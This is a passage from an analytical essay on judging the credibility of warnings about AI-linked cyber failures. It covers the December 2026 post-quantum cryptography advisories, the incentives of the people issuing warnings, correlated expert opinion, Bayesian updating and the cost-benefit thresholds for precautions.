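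A *demonstrated fault* removes doubt that the weakness exists, but some demonstrations are easier for outsiders to check than others. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a new way to attack a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and recover the keys within hours. The AES result only makes an attack faster, which is harder to confirm. A computer can check the proof, but an expert still has to check that the theorem means what people think it means.

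Including a date and threshold in a warning does little to show that it is true, but it lets others check the warning publicly, and experts who expect to be checked have a reason to be careful.

Confirmation from separate evidence makes a warning much more credible than repetition does. If a second team finds the same fault in its own tests, the first team is unlikely to have made it up or misread its results. Newspaper reports that only quote the first team add no further evidence, however many there are.

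*Smaller failures of the same kind* show that at least part of the route to mass failure works in practice. For example, the WannaCry worm followed a smaller ransomware attack on an NHS trust. The kind of failure matters because a failed router is weak evidence that attackers can get into a bank.

When people make a personal sacrifice to issue a warning, that is evidence they are sincere, since people rarely give something up to support a claim they think is false. But it is poor evidence that they are right. In 1999, for example, some people spent their own money stockpiling canned food for widespread Y2K failures that never happened.

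The last indicator is a *statement of what would change the warner's mind*. Attar and Habib could have written, for instance, that they would halve their estimate if the number of newly exploited vulnerabilities fell for six months. Without such a statement, an author can interpret any outcome as support for the warning, even a month with few attacks.

### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

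Banks, browsers and software suppliers use public-key cryptography to set up private connections with strangers and to prove who signed a message or an update. Most of it relies on methods called RSA or elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer could break both, so in 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, released replacements known as post-quantum cryptography, which organisations expected to have years to adopt.

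On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Its new reason was that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use, according to the press release reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). The same day the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said jointly that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

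Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse also said there was no immediate threat, that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and that the public should not worry about their bank accounts. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

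The NSA's warning is compatible with the US government's reassuring statement, which the NSA also signed, although *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) presented the agency as disagreeing with the rest of the government about the urgency. Even if a practical attack is years away, an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them then. If a company's messages must stay secret for ten years and it needs four years to switch encryption, an attack that arrives at any time in the next 14 years could expose some of them.

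How much this matters depends on how long the secret must be kept. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), Steven Bellovin of Columbia University points out that the NSA wants to protect some secrets for 75 years or more, while he does not much care who can read his Amazon purchases by then.

Forged signatures could cause a mass failure, whereas stolen secrets do not amount to one. Hurst (2026) notes in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that if forging became practical, an attacker could impersonate a server or sign a software update. Millions of computers might then install a malicious update that appeared to come from a trusted supplier, much as they installed CrowdStrike's faulty rule in 2024. Neither the agencies nor the two companies have predicted this.

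### How to weigh evidence that nobody may see

Secrecy is almost useless for judging whether a company's warning is credible. A company would withhold the method for exploiting a weakness to keep it from attackers if the danger were real, but also to avoid being caught if it were exaggerating. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the silence of outside experts signals neither agreement nor doubt, because those who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access if they talk.

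Outsiders tried to infer the finding from the NSA's technical advisory, which tells operators to list the algorithms they use and look for certain ones in particular. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda noticed that these include the common 256-bit elliptic curves but not RSA, and concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that those curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought.

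Hurst read the same list and was less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance specified RSA with long keys and a larger curve, so he would expect the new advisory to recommend them whether or not there was a new attack. The wording is hardly evidence of an attack if it is about equally likely without one.

Valsorda's better clue is that the NSA now allows a widely available hybrid, which combines a 256-bit curve with a post-quantum method, after previously recommending against hybrids. An agency that drops a long-standing objection is probably in a hurry, but the change supports the urgency more than it supports any theory about which algorithm has failed.

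Leaks and hints need particular caution. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed, and he told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. He then walked this back and told them to follow the NSA's guidelines, according to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026). The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one common curve was broken, but he added that cryptographers use "broken" in a special sense. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, said people were reading too much into the advisories. Prince and Schneier's source may have been passing on the same briefing, so their remarks could amount to one piece of evidence.

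Three pieces of evidence are stronger. Two competing companies say they found weaknesses separately, which makes a simple mistake less likely. The NCSC called the discovery valid, though it was told about it by the United States through classified channels, and it is unclear whether the NCSC's own mathematicians checked the work. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. Together these make it very likely that a real weakness exists, but they are weak evidence of how expensive an attack would be.

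The separate discoveries are also a reason to hurry. If two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, a third group could too, and it might not tell anyone.

Anthropic's research on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum cryptography standards, shows how much easier it is to judge a warning when the evidence is public. Rumours of a devastating breakthrough spread in late November. Anthropic published its results on 30 November, and an outside panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, assessed them. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put* (Knodel, 2026) reports that the panel found the new attack would need more computation than known attacks.

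A company that claims to have a secret attack on a public-key algorithm can sometimes prove that it works without revealing the method. A panel could generate a new key pair, give the company the public key and ask it to work out the private key. The panel would still learn which algorithm was weak. The company could not pass the test if a full attack were still impractical to run, but breaking a smaller key would be better evidence than another press release.

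### Who gains from alarm, and who gains from calm

Most of the people who warned about AI-linked failures in 2026 could gain from being believed. Gartner's *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (2026) advertises security conferences in six cities and a report for clients. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, which Axios lists among the signatories of the August open letter, sell security products. So does Booz Allen, the consulting firm whose chief executive told VandeHei and Allen to "take as many precautions as you can". Bridgewater could profit if it places its bets before other investors become frightened, and news outlets gain readers from alarming stories.

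The interests of AI companies are more mixed. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as preparing what could be record share offerings. They want investors to believe their models are powerful and governments to believe the risks are acceptable. When OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber risk, it was also advertising what the model could do. But such announcements invite regulation, so they are not simply marketing.

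People can also gain from playing down a threat. A bank that admits its systems are fragile may lose customers, and a minister who does so may cause a panic. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the cryptographic weaknesses and kept quiet to exploit them. Nobody without access to classified information can answer that, but an agency exploiting such weaknesses would have a strong reason to say little. Some sceptics have products to sell. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, who told Johnson that people were using cybersecurity as an excuse for "AI doomer arguments", works for SentinelOne. The company sells the sort of conventional defences that sceptics say can largely control the threat.

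A warning is weaker evidence when it comes from someone with an interest in giving it, because that person is likely to give it whether or not it is true. Suppose an engineer with nothing to gain would warn of a danger in 80 per cent of cases where it was real and 10 per cent of cases where it was not. The engineer's warning is then eight times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, and it should raise a listener's estimate of the probability of danger from 3 per cent to about 20 per cent. If a salesperson would warn in 90 per cent of real cases and 60 per cent of false ones, the warning is only 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real, and it should raise the same estimate to a little over 4 per cent.

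A source's interests matter when people have to take its word for a claim, but not when they can check the argument themselves. Anthropic benefits when the public thinks its AI is good at mathematics, but that has no bearing on whether its lattice proofs are correct. The review group could assess the attack without considering Anthropic's motives. Outsiders have only the companies' word for the secret weaknesses announced in December, so those companies' interests deserve more attention.

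### Why fifty experts can count as two

VandeHei and Allen write that the more than 50 leaders they spoke to were unanimous. Their agreement would be much stronger evidence if each leader had reached the conclusion independently. People who read the same reports, attend the same briefings and watched the same outages in November are likely to make the same mistakes.

The formula that Kohli applied to language models works for people too. If the errors of any two of *n* experts have a correlation of *ρ*, the group counts as this many independent experts:

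effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

The formula follows from the variance of an average. If each expert's error has variance *v*, the average of *n* independent errors has variance *v*/*n*. If the errors instead have pairwise correlation *ρ*, the variance is *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*, because averaging does not remove the error that the experts share.

| Correlation between errors | Effective number of 50 experts |
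|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 |

At a correlation of 0.5, even 5,000 experts would count as only two independent experts. Five experts with a correlation of 0.1 would count as about 3.6, so a journalist could learn more from five people with different sources of information than from 50 who share one.

Nobody has measured how correlated the assessments of the leaders in the column are, but the correlation is probably high. VandeHei and Allen say the assessments draw on "private intelligence" and an understanding of what AI can do, and many of the leaders may have received the same intelligence. The leaders' opposing views on AI policy make a shared motive less likely, but they could still be relying on the same briefing about hackers.

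Unanimous agreement among experts is a little suspicious. If a statement is true and each of 50 independent experts has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing with it, all 50 will agree only about once in 200 times. Unanimity therefore probably means that the experts are not independent or that the statement is too vague for anyone to reject.

### The indicators applied to four warnings

| Indicator | Gartner | Bridgewater | Axios column | Cryptography |
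|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Yes, for a power grid | Explains how attackers get in, less how damage spreads | Same | In outline only |
| Demonstrated fault | No | Many real vulnerabilities, none shown to endanger an economy | Same | Yes, according to officials, but not in public |
| Date and threshold | Date only | Date only | Date only | Neither |
| Separate evidence | None offered | Others also find that attackers are getting faster | Doubtful | Two companies, and partly the NCSC |
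| Smaller failures | Few, and minor | Attacks on banks in Japan and South Korea | Mostly accidents | None known |
| Cost to the warner | None visible | Its investments, by an unknown amount | None visible | Early replacement of its own systems |
| What would change its mind | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The number of favourable entries is a poor guide to a warning's credibility, because the indicators differ in importance and support different claims. The cryptography warning has the best evidence of a real fault, but it makes the most modest claim, which is that a weakness exists and organisations should replace the affected systems sooner. Bridgewater has better evidence than Gartner or the Axios column, but its claim is much bolder and needs more support.

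None of the warnings includes a statement of what would change its author's mind. Such a statement is the easiest indicator of credibility to supply, since it takes one sentence and reveals no secrets.

### From 3 per cent to one in three

How strong would the evidence have to be to justify Bridgewater's figure? Suppose someone starts with a 3 per cent chance of an economically destabilising attack within a year, roughly what Laplace's rule gives after 30 years without one. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, is simplest in odds:

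new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if an attack is coming / chance of the evidence if it is not)

A probability of 3 per cent is odds of 3 to 97, or 0.031. A probability of 33 per cent is odds of 33 to 67, or 0.49. Raising the probability of an attack from 3 to 33 per cent therefore requires evidence that is about 16 times as likely to appear if an attack is coming as if one is not.

Attar and Habib's evidence includes a record of cyber incidents, which they compiled from public disclosures, news coverage and company filings and adjusted for reporting delays. Both the number of incidents and the share attributed to AI have risen steeply, and they report that security professionals call the previous month "Black October". They also describe a wave of damaging attacks on financial institutions in Japan and South Korea that led Japan to allocate about $63 million to cyber defence.

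The table gives a rough guess at the strength of their main points. Other people would choose different numbers.

| Evidence | Chance if an attack is coming | Chance if it is not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-days in use double | 90% | 45% | 2 |
| Time from disclosure to exploitation falls by almost two-thirds | 80% | 50% | 1.6 |
| Damaging attacks on banks in two countries | 60% | 30% | 2 |
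| Microsoft has a large accidental outage | 10% | 10% | 1 |

If the four pieces of evidence were independent, their ratios would multiply to 6.4 and raise the estimate from 3 per cent to about 17 per cent. But the first two probably both result from attackers having better AI. If the second adds nothing to the first, the combined ratio is 4 and the estimate is about 11 per cent. On these guesses, the published evidence justifies raising the estimate a lot, but not to one in three.

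A ratio of 16 would need more specific evidence, such as proof that intruders had gained control of the payment systems at several large banks, if that would happen in 48 per cent of the years before a disaster and only 3 per cent of other years. Bridgewater may have private evidence this strong, but outsiders cannot count evidence they have not seen.

The starting figure matters as much as the evidence. Someone who started at 10 per cent would need a ratio of only about 4.4 to reach 33 per cent, close to what the table gives. A higher starting figure can reasonably be defended, since quiet years before capable AI existed may be a poor guide to 2027. But anyone who starts at 10 per cent *because* attackers now have better AI has already used most of the evidence in the table's first two rows, and counting it again would exaggerate the danger.

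### What to believe and what to do

People who disagree about a probability can often agree about a precaution. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a $50 billion loss if the disaster came. On average it pays for itself if

*p* > cost / loss prevented = $1 billion / $50 billion = 2%

Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 3 per cent and someone who puts it at 33 per cent should both want a precaution that would prevent a $50 billion loss and costs less than $1.5 billion. Their disagreement would matter if the precaution cost $10 billion, because it would then be worth buying only if the chance of disaster were above 20 per cent.

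Real precautions seldom work perfectly, and some cause harm. If the $1 billion precaution prevented only half the loss, the threshold would double to 4 per cent. If it worked fully but had a 1 per cent chance of causing a $50 billion outage, its expected cost would rise to $1.5 billion and the threshold to 3 per cent. But a precaution such as tested backups also helps with accidents, so it may be worth buying even if no attack comes.

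The same reasoning applies to the cryptography warnings. Hurst says that he and Valsorda need not settle which algorithms are weak before acting, because both recommend protecting long-lived secrets with post-quantum methods now. The harm from delay is irreversible, since nobody can take back traffic that an eavesdropper has already recorded. Soghoian fears a rushed upgrade on the scale of the year 2000 repairs, without the years of planning and testing. He cites November's air traffic failure as an example of what a network change can do.

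The two positions are compatible if organisations set priorities. An intelligence agency should switch its secret communications quickly, while a water company should test the new software before it can affect the pumps. The NCSC has taken roughly this approach, calling for urgent action but keeping its existing timetable, which asks organisations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030.

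A precaution can be worthwhile for a country but a bad investment for the company that has to pay for it. Suppose a bank would have to spend the $1 billion but would bear only $2 billion of the $50 billion loss, while its customers and other businesses bore the rest. The bank's own threshold would be 50 per cent, so it would refuse to pay even if it fully believed Bridgewater. A more convincing warning would not help, but a subsidy or a legal requirement might.
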